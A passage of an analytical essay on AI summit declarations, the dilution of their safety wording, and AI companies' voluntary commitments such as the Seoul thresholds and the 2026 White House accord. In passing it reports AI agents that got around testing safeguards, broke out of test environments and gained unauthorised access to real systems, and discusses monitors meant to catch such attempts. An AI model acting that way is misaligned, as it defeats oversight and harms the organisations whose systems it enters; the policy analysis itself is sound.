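| 3 | B, C, D, E | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | C, D, E | 30% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | D, E | 15% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
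| 9 | E | 5% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The best score is 2.0 with all five parties and 1.5 without A, which the other four can reach with a rule of 3 or a rule of 5. The weak, broad text therefore scores higher, and a drafter who weakened it to keep A did the right thing.

In the last column, strengths below 3 achieve nothing, which reverses the answer: the text that everyone signed scores zero, while the narrower ones keep their scores. Much of the disagreement about dilution is about which column is closer to the truth, which can differ between measures. Reports of AI incidents are probably useful even when governments share only some of them. But a stop rule that lets each developer vouch for its own safeguards may change nobody's behaviour, however many countries endorse it.

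The result is also sensitive to A's limit. If a new government in A lowers it from 2 to 1, the rule that everyone accepts scores only 1.0, and the other four do better without A. If someone persuades A to raise its limit from 2 to 3, all five can adopt a rule of 3 and the score rises to 3.0. Raising any other party's limit by one point leaves the best score at 2.0. This is a reason to spend effort on moving the largest reluctant party instead of rewriting the text to suit it. Governments sometimes manage this. In the 1980s, other European governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain alone resisted a directive on large combustion plants, and Britain then made concessions.

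Leaving A out is less attractive for two reasons. First, the other parties may accept strict rules only if A does too, because they fear that A will get the technology first. If each of their limits drops by one point when A stays outside, their best score falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Second, if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, a rule that covers half of frontier development does much less than half as much good as one that covers all of it. Someone who believes that one developer is enough, and also that weak rules achieve nothing, will find none of the options in the table satisfactory.

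The order of proposals can matter as much as anyone's limit. Suppose A prefers a weaker rule to a stronger one, the others prefer the reverse, and everyone prefers either rule to nothing. If the chair proposes the stronger rule first, A can reject it, knowing that the others will then accept the weaker one. If the chair proposes the weaker rule first, the others can reject it, knowing that A will then accept the stronger one. Hovi and Sprinz use such a case to show that even unanimity does not guarantee the weakest outcome. This works only if each proposal gets one vote and nobody can credibly threaten to walk out. Summits don't hold such votes, but the host decides which draft the others see first.

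### Must a broad agreement be shallow?

The example assumes that all the parties adopt the same rule. Its conclusion depends mostly on that assumption, which political scientists have argued about for decades.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were replying to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties and had concluded that punishing violations matters little. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She finds about as many wrong notes at fifteen of its concerts as at fifteen in a rival district that has kept up its support for music, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has not checked whether her own orchestras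 switched to easier pieces. They argue that governments, too, choose treaties they can keep without much trouble.

They back this with a model of two countries whose tariffs start at 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if a country that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even if the punishment never ends, the deepest cut the countries can sustain is about 37%. An AI summit has no punishment for cheating, so by this reasoning its text would be shallow even if only ten governments signed it. This fits the Seoul leaders' declaration rather well, but it can't explain the later decline, since the Bletchley and Seoul texts had no enforcement either.

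In later work, the same three researchers claimed that agreements which start with few members tend to become deeper. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, reconstructs their reasoning with eleven states that must choose one common limit on pollution by majority vote. If all eleven vote, they get the limit that the sixth-strictest state prefers. If only the five strictest form a club, they get the stricter limit that the third-strictest prefers. The common limit becomes weaker as more lenient states join.

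Gilligan shows that this conclusion follows from requiring every member to adopt the same level. In his model, a proposer names the countries to invite and a separate level for each, and bargaining continues until all of them accept. The trade-off then disappears, because leaving out a reluctant country loses whatever it would have done without making anyone else do more. He points out that real agreements often work like this. The Kyoto Protocol gave each country its own emissions target, and the founders of the postwar trade system admitted some of the world's most protectionist countries without debating whether they would hold the others back.

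If each of the five parties in the example does as much as its own limit allows, the total score is 3.5, or 2.5 if rules with a strength below 3 achieve nothing. Both scores are higher than any in the table. But A does half of the world's frontier development under a rule of strength 2, while E, which does a twentieth, follows a rule of strength 9. E's voters may reasonably ask why their rule is so much stricter.

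The trade-off seems to apply to the summit declarations because they offer every government the same wording. Phrases such as "as appropriate" let each government choose its own level of commitment, but it does so in private and can change that level without telling anyone. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, listed its targets publicly. The closest equivalent at the summits is the side text. In New Delhi, far fewer governments endorsed the charter on access to AI than endorsed the declaration that takes note of it. This suggests that the pressure to weaken commitments is strongest on the main declaration, and that a government seeking a stricter commitment should try to put it elsewhere.

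Other researchers doubt the trade-off between breadth and depth. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) calls it "too simple and probably misleading", because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* (Chacha and Nussipov) argues that, in trade deals, the trade-off appears when a large group makes its first agreement, because the members want such different things, but not in follow-up agreements. The AI summits have met repeatedly, but each host writes a new text, so the texts are more like a series of first agreements.

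### New governments, new hosts and more members

Changes of government, countries joining late and the host's choice of agenda could also explain the weaker texts. The first two partly work through the law of the least ambitious program, because a new government or a late joiner can become the least enthusiastic member. The host's choice of agenda is a more serious rival to the law, because a host that doesn't want to talk about risk can leave it out even if nobody objects to discussing it.

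Britain and the United States both changed government between Seoul and Paris. The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks when the Paris summit opened, and Vice President Vance told the delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." This is what one would expect if A's limit had fallen. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the US had made it a condition that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's effects on the environment, or the United Nations.

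But France had changed the summit's focus before Trump took office. It renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave more room to innovation and economic opportunity, and the ministers in Seoul were already using that name in May 2024, almost six months before the American election. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a meeting at which risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies and researchers presented their work on security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The draft declaration of 7 February, which has no thresholds, came 18 days after Trump took office. Washington had time to send a list of objections,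 but its influence in those 18 days can hardly explain why France had organised a different kind of summit.

For Paris, the host's agenda seems to explain the weaker text better than the search for agreement does. France weakened the safety content mostly because it wanted to talk about something else, which counts as a change of aims under the definition of dilution. But most of the other governments that had signed the ministers' statement in Seoul also signed in Paris, and some of them may well have preferred to discuss safety but kept quiet.

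A country's aims can also change without a change of government. In November 2026, under the same president, France signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, whose signatories list loss of control among the risks to reduce.

The growth in membership since Bletchley is the weakest of the three explanations. Adding a party whose consent counts can shrink the set of texts that everyone accepts and can never enlarge it, but the newcomers have not been especially reluctant. Finland, Norway, Kazakhstan, Moldova and South Africa had signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts, and in September 2026 their leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier models. The early members also accepted the weaker wording readily. Nearly all the countries whose ministers had signed in Seoul endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. If they still wanted thresholds, they could have written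 a side text for a smaller group, but there is little sign that they tried.

### Two refusals in Paris

The Paris statement placed no duties on developers, yet two of the countries that matter most for frontier AI refused to sign it.

The British government complained that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". The American government's reason is less certain, but Ó hÉigeartaigh reports wide speculation that the wording on diversity and inclusion was part of it. If both accounts are right, Britain refused to sign because the text left out too much, and the United States refused partly because of what it included.

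Underdal's law doesn't account for the British complaint. In the example, each party accepts any rule up to its limit, so none rejects a text for being too weak. Real governments might, if they think that signing a weak text would waste their endorsement or hinder a better one. Suppose that D and E refuse to sign any rule below 3. Then no rule is acceptable to A, D and E together, and weakening the text enough to win A's signature loses those of D and E.

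But a year after refusing to endorse the Paris text, Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has hardly more practical clarity. This makes the official reason for its refusal doubtful. The US also refused in Paris and endorsed in New Delhi. Two summits can't prove anything, but a British wish to stay close to Washington fits this record at least as well.

The American case fits the law poorly in another way. The final Paris statement does not mention existential risk, so the US got what it reportedly asked for on that point, perhaps without much resistance, given what France wanted. But the signatories kept an observatory of AI's energy use and a commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance. The text would have cost American companies nothing, and as far as anyone can tell, the US refused to sign because it objected to the topics and wording.

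The idea of a least ambitious programme applies differently when a text requires almost nothing, because the parties have no duties to bargain over and bargain over vocabulary instead. A word stays in if no important government dislikes it. Each camp dislikes some words, so a host that tries to please everyone will end up with a short list of adjectives such as "secure" and "trustworthy", which is roughly what the New Delhi summit produced.

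### "Maximise the number" in New Delhi

India's signature drive is the clearest case of a host that put broad agreement first. The summit was supposed to release its declaration on Friday 20 February 2026. According to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026), the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that day that there was "huge consensus" on the text and that India was "just trying to maximise the number". He said he had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80, but he would not say what they had signed.

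The drafters had settled the wording before the extra day, so the extra day did not weaken the declaration. If the wish for signatures weakened the text, it did so earlier, when the drafters were deciding what to propose to the other participants. A host that plans to announce the number of signatories has a strong reason to leave out anything that might reduce it. Outsiders cannot observe those decisions, and the text would look the same if India simply cared more about access to AI than about catastrophic risk. Both explanations could be true. The best evidence of an objection is that the proposed "AI Safety Commons" was renamed during the negotiations, since India itself had chosen the word "safety" two months earlier.

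The US endorsed the declaration in the same week that its delegation rejected global governance of AI. These positions are consistent, because the endorsers agreed to nothing that resembles global governance. The endorsement fits Underdal's law, since the text had become weak enough for the most reluctant large party. But the law assumes that the parties consider the measure only on its own merits, and they may not have done so in New Delhi. On the same Friday, the US and India published a separate declaration, in which they promised an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". American technology companies had spent the week announcing deals and infrastructure projects in India. Endorsing a harmless text is an easy courtesy to a host with whom one is doing business, and the US might have endorsed a somewhat stronger text too.

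Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against this kind of summit a year before. He warned that trying to cover acceleration, extreme risks, inclusion and social harms together in India would produce "watered down outputs" at best. He recommended separate talks focused narrowly on safety and security, and expected the narrow focus to make it easier to bring in the United States. His warning held up well, but his expectation about the United States has done worse, as the texts of autumn 2026 show.

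### September 2026: light rules by consensus, strict demands from twenty

On 2 September 2026, ministers from the G20 group of large economies met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and agreed on the Carolina Principles, a US proposal. Business Standard describes them as non-binding guidelines for lighter-touch governance of AI and other emerging technologies, and reports that China and Russia backed them along with everyone else. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that getting "all 20 countries" to agree was "an enormous amount of work" (IANS, 2026). The text names no countries and is issued in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

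The G20 ministers' *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) never mentions artificial intelligence by name or uses the word "safety". It lists 24 principles under the heading "We aim to". The ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", to keep new regulation for matters that existing law cannot handle, to offer companies supervised exemptions from some rules, and to consider what would be lost by delaying a technology when they decide how to regulate it. G20 leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at their December summit in Doral, Florida.

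The Chapel Hill principles, like the New Delhi text, appear weak and have unanimous support. But nobody has shown that the governments began with a strict proposal and gave it up. The US wanted light rules and asked for them. Many of the other governments are competing for investment and may have wanted much the same. If so, the principles reflect a shared preference and were not diluted.

There are signs of weakening in the opposite direction, though. Business Standard reports that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The published text has no such principle, so either the report is imprecise or the American position was stronger earlier. The ministers also added the kind of hedges that safety campaigners know well. Experimental exemptions come with "appropriate risk management as permitted under applicable legal frameworks", and countries should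 apply everything "in a flexible manner". In the accompanying statement, the G20 (2026) ministers speak of "risk-based approaches" and call on members to make their own policies. A European government can endorse all of this and leave the EU's AI Act unchanged.

Hovi and Sprinz describe a similar case. In the 1990s, Britain proposed limiting the powers of the European Court of Justice. This would have reduced cooperation, but the unanimity requirement blocked it, because consensus protects whatever already exists. In Chapel Hill, the ambitious programme was deregulation, and the reluctant parties were governments with rules to defend. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, did not sound persuaded by the case for deregulation. After the meeting, she pointed to the recent attacks by rogue AI models and said that governments needed to prepare for such risks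 together.

Nineteen days later, several of the same governments signed a quite different text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to do their work. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

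The call brought back thresholds, which had disappeared from the summit texts after Seoul. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it, and the other signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The text stayed open for others to join, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Press reports of 22 countries mistakenly count leaders, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the US, China, Britain and France among the countries that had not signed.

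A small group made strict demands in the call, while a group that includes every major power agreed on light rules in the Carolina Principles. This contrast supports the law of the least ambitious program up to a point, but the call demands more of others than its signatories commit to do themselves. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing without undertaking to require it by law, and they ask UN members to "explore" an institution. Hindustan Times notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The strict demands were easier to agree on because the group of twenty did not include the two leading AI powers and was mainly asking others to act.

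The call also contains the best direct evidence of dilution in any of these texts, because one of its organisers explained a choice of wording. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body within the UN system, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the account of the interview in enikos.gr's *AI*, he said the organisers had to leave the matter open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it belonged to the UN. The site takes this as a reference to Trump. If so, the organisers softened the call partly for a government that was absent and did not sign. The call also stops short of asking for a pause or a slowdown. Leaving the choice of body open may still help, because Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take the idea up, and a text that insisted on the UN would have been harder to pass on to them.

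Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye belong to the G20 and also signed the call, as did the president of the Commission, which represents the EU in both places. If Lutnick's account of unanimity is right, these governments endorsed both light rules and strict demands within three weeks. One can reconcile the two, because the ministers in Chapel Hill left room for new regulation of problems that existing law cannot address, and a model that breaks out of its test environment is a good candidate. But if a government will sign both texts, we can infer little about its preferences from either signature.

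Both the size of the group and the circumstances changed between New Delhi and September. The leaders justified their call with recent cases of AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Fear makes governments accept stronger measures, however many of them are negotiating.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November supports the same conclusion. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, and the developers among them commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down even during training. Some of the weaker wording remains, since they also "recognize the value" of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text exists in two versions. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and describes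 the urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version that Government.nl published a day later also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine states, and adds verification as a fourth priority. If the Dutch version is the later one, the text became slightly stronger, by one word, as the group grew, which is the opposite of what the law would lead one to expect.

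Neither narrow text gained the support of the United States, even though both concentrate on the most advanced models, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended. However, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the November declaration. This weakens the link between countries and coverage that the five-party example assumes, because a text can reach a large part of American frontier development without the US government's support.

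### How to read a long list of signatures

Critics and defenders of the broad texts agree on who signed and disagree about what that means.

On the sceptical reading, wide support for a text shows that the industry and its friends found nothing in it to worry about. If a rule pleases the people it would constrain, it probably does not constrain them. The Carolina Principles are the obvious example. Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman attended the Chapel Hill meeting and supported the American call for a hands-off approach. Huang told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and that companies should take responsibility for developing the technology safely.

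This inference is reasonable for a text that nobody opposes, but not for every text that a company signs. OpenAI also signed the November declaration, in which developers accept a duty to build in shutdown mechanisms. Companies may welcome a demanding text because it binds their competitors, because they want predictable law, or because their own work frightens them. What a signature shows depends on what the text requires.

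A more hopeful view is that governments can strengthen a vague text after many of them have signed it. They have at least agreed that the subject belongs on the agenda, and their officials know each other. The postwar trade system began by inviting countries widely. Ó hÉigeartaigh was bitterly disappointed by the Paris summit, but still credits France and Britain with bringing both the US and China to their summits and hopes that others can build on this.

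The follow-up that a text sets out gives some support to one reading or the other. The Seoul ministers set themselves a task and a target date, though they didn't meet it. The September call was left open to new signatories and named the forums meant to take it further. The New Delhi Declaration offers little to build on. It has no dated next step, and India's minister was counting signatures before he would say what the text contained.

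We can learn more from a country's refusal to sign than from its signature. When the US stayed out of the Paris statement, it showed that it would not sign even a mild text if it objected to the topics, and the next host could plan around that. Its signature in New Delhi could reflect active support, indifference, courtesy to India, or a belief that the document would never matter. Ninety countries signed that document, and for most of them we cannot tell which of these reasons applied.

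## What did AI companies promise, and did they keep it?

Most of the summit declarations were too vague for a government to break. Companies' promises are easier to check, since a company either has or hasn't published a safety framework. AI companies have made four main sets of promises alongside governments since 2023. None is legally binding or carries a penalty, so a company that breaks one risks only embarrassment. In the table, "limit" means a risk threshold.

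| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Models covered | Future models stronger than a stated baseline | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | AI systems in general | Frontier models, in training and in use |
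| Who sets the limit | No limit | Each company | No limit | No limit |
| Who checks | Nobody | Each company, with outsiders if it wishes | Nobody | An auditor the company chooses, and a committee of its board |
| Already company practice | Probably much of it, at the largest companies | Several companies had frameworks | Some companies published usage data | Many companies had safety teams |

### Eight promises without a limit

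The Biden administration obtained the first set of promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before releasing them.

The most detailed study of these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, share information about risks with each other and with governments, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They also promised to reward people who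 report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of the eight commitments sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. A company that tests whether its model can help with chemical weapons has kept the first commitment, whatever the result. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

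The July text also covered very little at first. Its promises about particular systems applied only to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models at that frontier. The testing promises therefore covered none of the models the companies were selling when they signed. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out this clause within days.

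In September the White House changed the baseline to the signing company's own best model. Any model beyond the industry's frontier is also beyond its maker's previous best, so the new wording covers everything the old wording did and more. Under the July wording, Adobe or Cohere would not have had to run any tests if they never built anything stronger than GPT-4. The text therefore became a little stronger while the number of signatories more than doubled, the opposite of what the law of the least ambitious program predicts. Perhaps nobody resisted because the duties were so loose.

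Much of that looseness comes from a few phrases. The companies "commit generally to" empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. They will work with industry peers and standards bodies "as appropriate towards developing" a technical framework for recognising AI-generated content. A company could probably meet that commitment by attending meetings. The published texts don't show which signatory, if any, asked for such phrases, but few companies seem likely to have refused to sign commitments worded this way.

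### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted word for word from the White House text, and applied them to all 16 companies. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they looked for documents the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents were main sources of the initial disagreement.

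The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The companies' highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images. This overstates their performance, because half of the 16 make no models that produce such content, and most of those got the points by default. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

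Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores. The other five companies each earned at most two of the three available points, so the total is at most 10 of a possible 48 points, or 21%.

Companies also scored poorly on some individual indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

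These scores measure what companies have made public, which may differ from what they have done. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, includes a promise to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well and have good reason to keep its methods secret, since describing them might help a thief, so a zero doesn't prove a breach. Some disclosure is evidently possible, though, because every weight-security indicator was met by at least one company. A point also doesn't prove that a company did what the White House had in mind. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is best understood as the share of the promises for which an outsider could find evidence a year or more after most companies had signed.

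It is unclear whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company published its models' capabilities, which the market encourages anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the list better. If so, the top scores partly reflect what those companies would have done without signing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else.

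The uniform wording explains some of the low scores. The White House asked even companies that largely don't develop models to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend different commitments for different parts of the industry. Treaties have the same problem in Gilligan's model, where a single rule for all members has to suit even the member it fits worst.

Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check by a journalist at MIT Technology Review, which relied on the companies' own answers. Six of the seven original signatories replied in 2024. The journalist found progress on testing, labelling and safety research, but less evidence on information sharing, reporting by outsiders and reporting to the public.

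One promise from the Bletchley summit was easier to check, because the British government was waiting for the companies to keep it. Four large developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British AI safety institute this access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that "the agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves".

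### The Seoul promise to stop

The Seoul agreements included the strongest promise in any of the four sets. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, including Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out a procedure.

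1. The company defines thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it adequately mitigated them. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
2. It assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, or how close it is. It does this before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep the risks within the thresholds.
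4. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below them.
5. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last step is close to the strict rule described in the first section, before the six edits weakened it. It has the threshold and the duty to stop, and it applies to development as well as release. By including development, the companies went further than the 27 ministers at the same summit, who recognised a role for governments only for models that are commercially or publicly available.

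But the company makes every judgement in the procedure. Suppose two developers each build a model that helps a trained biologist to make a pathogen but is little use to an amateur. The first developer set its threshold at meaningful help to anyone with a biology degree, and the second at the ability to guide an amateur through every step. If neither can find adequate safeguards, the first must stop and the second may release its model, and both will have kept their promise.

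The companies agreed that they should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and align them with relevant international agreements that those governments have joined. The ministers in Seoul had planned proposals that could have grown into such an agreement, but the plan lapsed before the Paris summit. When governments dropped their work on thresholds, they also weakened the companies' promise, because they left no common standard to compare the companies' thresholds with.

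The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the commitments. Companies may withhold information if sharing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The widest gap is in the last commitment, under which a company explains "how, if at all," it involves governments, academics and the public in assessing its models and its framework. A company that involves none of them can comply by saying so. The definition of frontier AI also leaves a gap, because a developer whose models trail the best ones can argue that the commitments don't apply to it yet.

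The UK government announced in the summary at the top of its press release that companies had committed to not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". It did not mention that the companies decide what is sufficient.

The commitments limit this freedom with one requirement, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Together with the duty to publish, this requires a company that sets an absurdly high threshold to do so publicly and give reasons.

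### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The companies promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in France in February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. By then four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten of the original sixteen had done so.

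METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page that collects the documents, lists the six companies that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR includes documents without endorsing their content, so twelve is only the number of companies that published something of the right kind.

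This record is better than the weight-security score, and the failures are quite concentrated. The six companies that did not publish include all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, Europe's best-known developer. The American companies that build the most capable models all published.

Chinese companies did make safety promises, despite the missing frameworks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 added risks from the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to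 copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it found anything or would have stopped if it had.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also publish a framework on time and later weaken it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. In it, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around roadmaps of planned safety work and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

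Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The same worry about competition lowered everyone's limits in the five-party example when the largest party stayed outside.

Critics saw the change as the loss of the one promise that could have cost a developer something. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, ran its report under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The exception is a wide one, because the leading developers are often within months of each other, and a pledge that lapses when a rival is close will therefore lapse most of the time. It also lapses when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so its argument was just as available when it made the pledge. What had changed by 2026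 was how much a pause would cost. (Both Anthropic and OpenAI did suspend some training later in 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.)

The change probably didn't breach the Seoul commitments. Their preamble allows a company's approach to all eight paragraphs to "evolve in the future", provided that the company publicly explains the change and its reasons. A signatory can therefore rewrite even the strongest promise, not to develop or deploy, which is in the fourth paragraph.

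A company could reach the same result without changing its promise, because the commitments let it define thresholds using deployment contexts and "other relevant risk factors". It could count only the risk its model adds beyond what rivals' models already make possible. Each new release by a competitor would then raise the threshold.

### A different subject in New Delhi

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 cover usage data and multilingual testing but contain no thresholds. The usage data is meant to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Anthropic, one of the largest signatories, had already been publishing reports of this kind since early 2025.

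Companies that promised multilingual testing can choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, nevertheless call the testing a clear requirement, "albeit nonbinding", and credit it to years of research and advocacy. The promise also has some value for safety, because a filter that blocks a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in Tamil.

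Calling these commitments diluted would be unfair without evidence that anyone had asked for more. They serve the camps concerned with access and with present harms, and the Indian developers that signed, such as BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, don't make the models that raise the question of when to stop. Fortune's description of them as "a pair of safety commitments" does need explaining, because someone who read only that heading could believe that the companies had renewed the promises they made in Seoul.

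### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after months in which AI agents had broken into real systems, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page document requires four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of these requirements.

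The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". In the second layer, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the other three.

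This accord is the firmest of the four texts on outside scrutiny. Under the Seoul commitments, a company only had to explain how it involved outsiders, if at all, whereas here each company commits to working with an outside party. The accord also covers training, so a company can't avoid the commitment by keeping a model in-house.

However, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs its monitoring to catch half of its agents' attempts to reach outside systems, and it does catch half, the auditor can report that it is working. An auditor with a fixed standard could report that half is not enough, but the accord provides no such standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

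The accord has no thresholds either, and no duty to stop. All six signatories were among the twelve companies that had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments by December 2025, so each had already accepted thresholds and a duty to stop in some form. The accord doesn't cancel those promises, but anyone who treats it as the current statement of what frontier developers owe the public would miss their strongest promise.

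The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could in time supply what the auditors lack. Unlike governments, the companies face legal risk when they coordinate like this. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A joint promise to stop at a common threshold would be more useful than six separate promises, but it would also look more like collusion.

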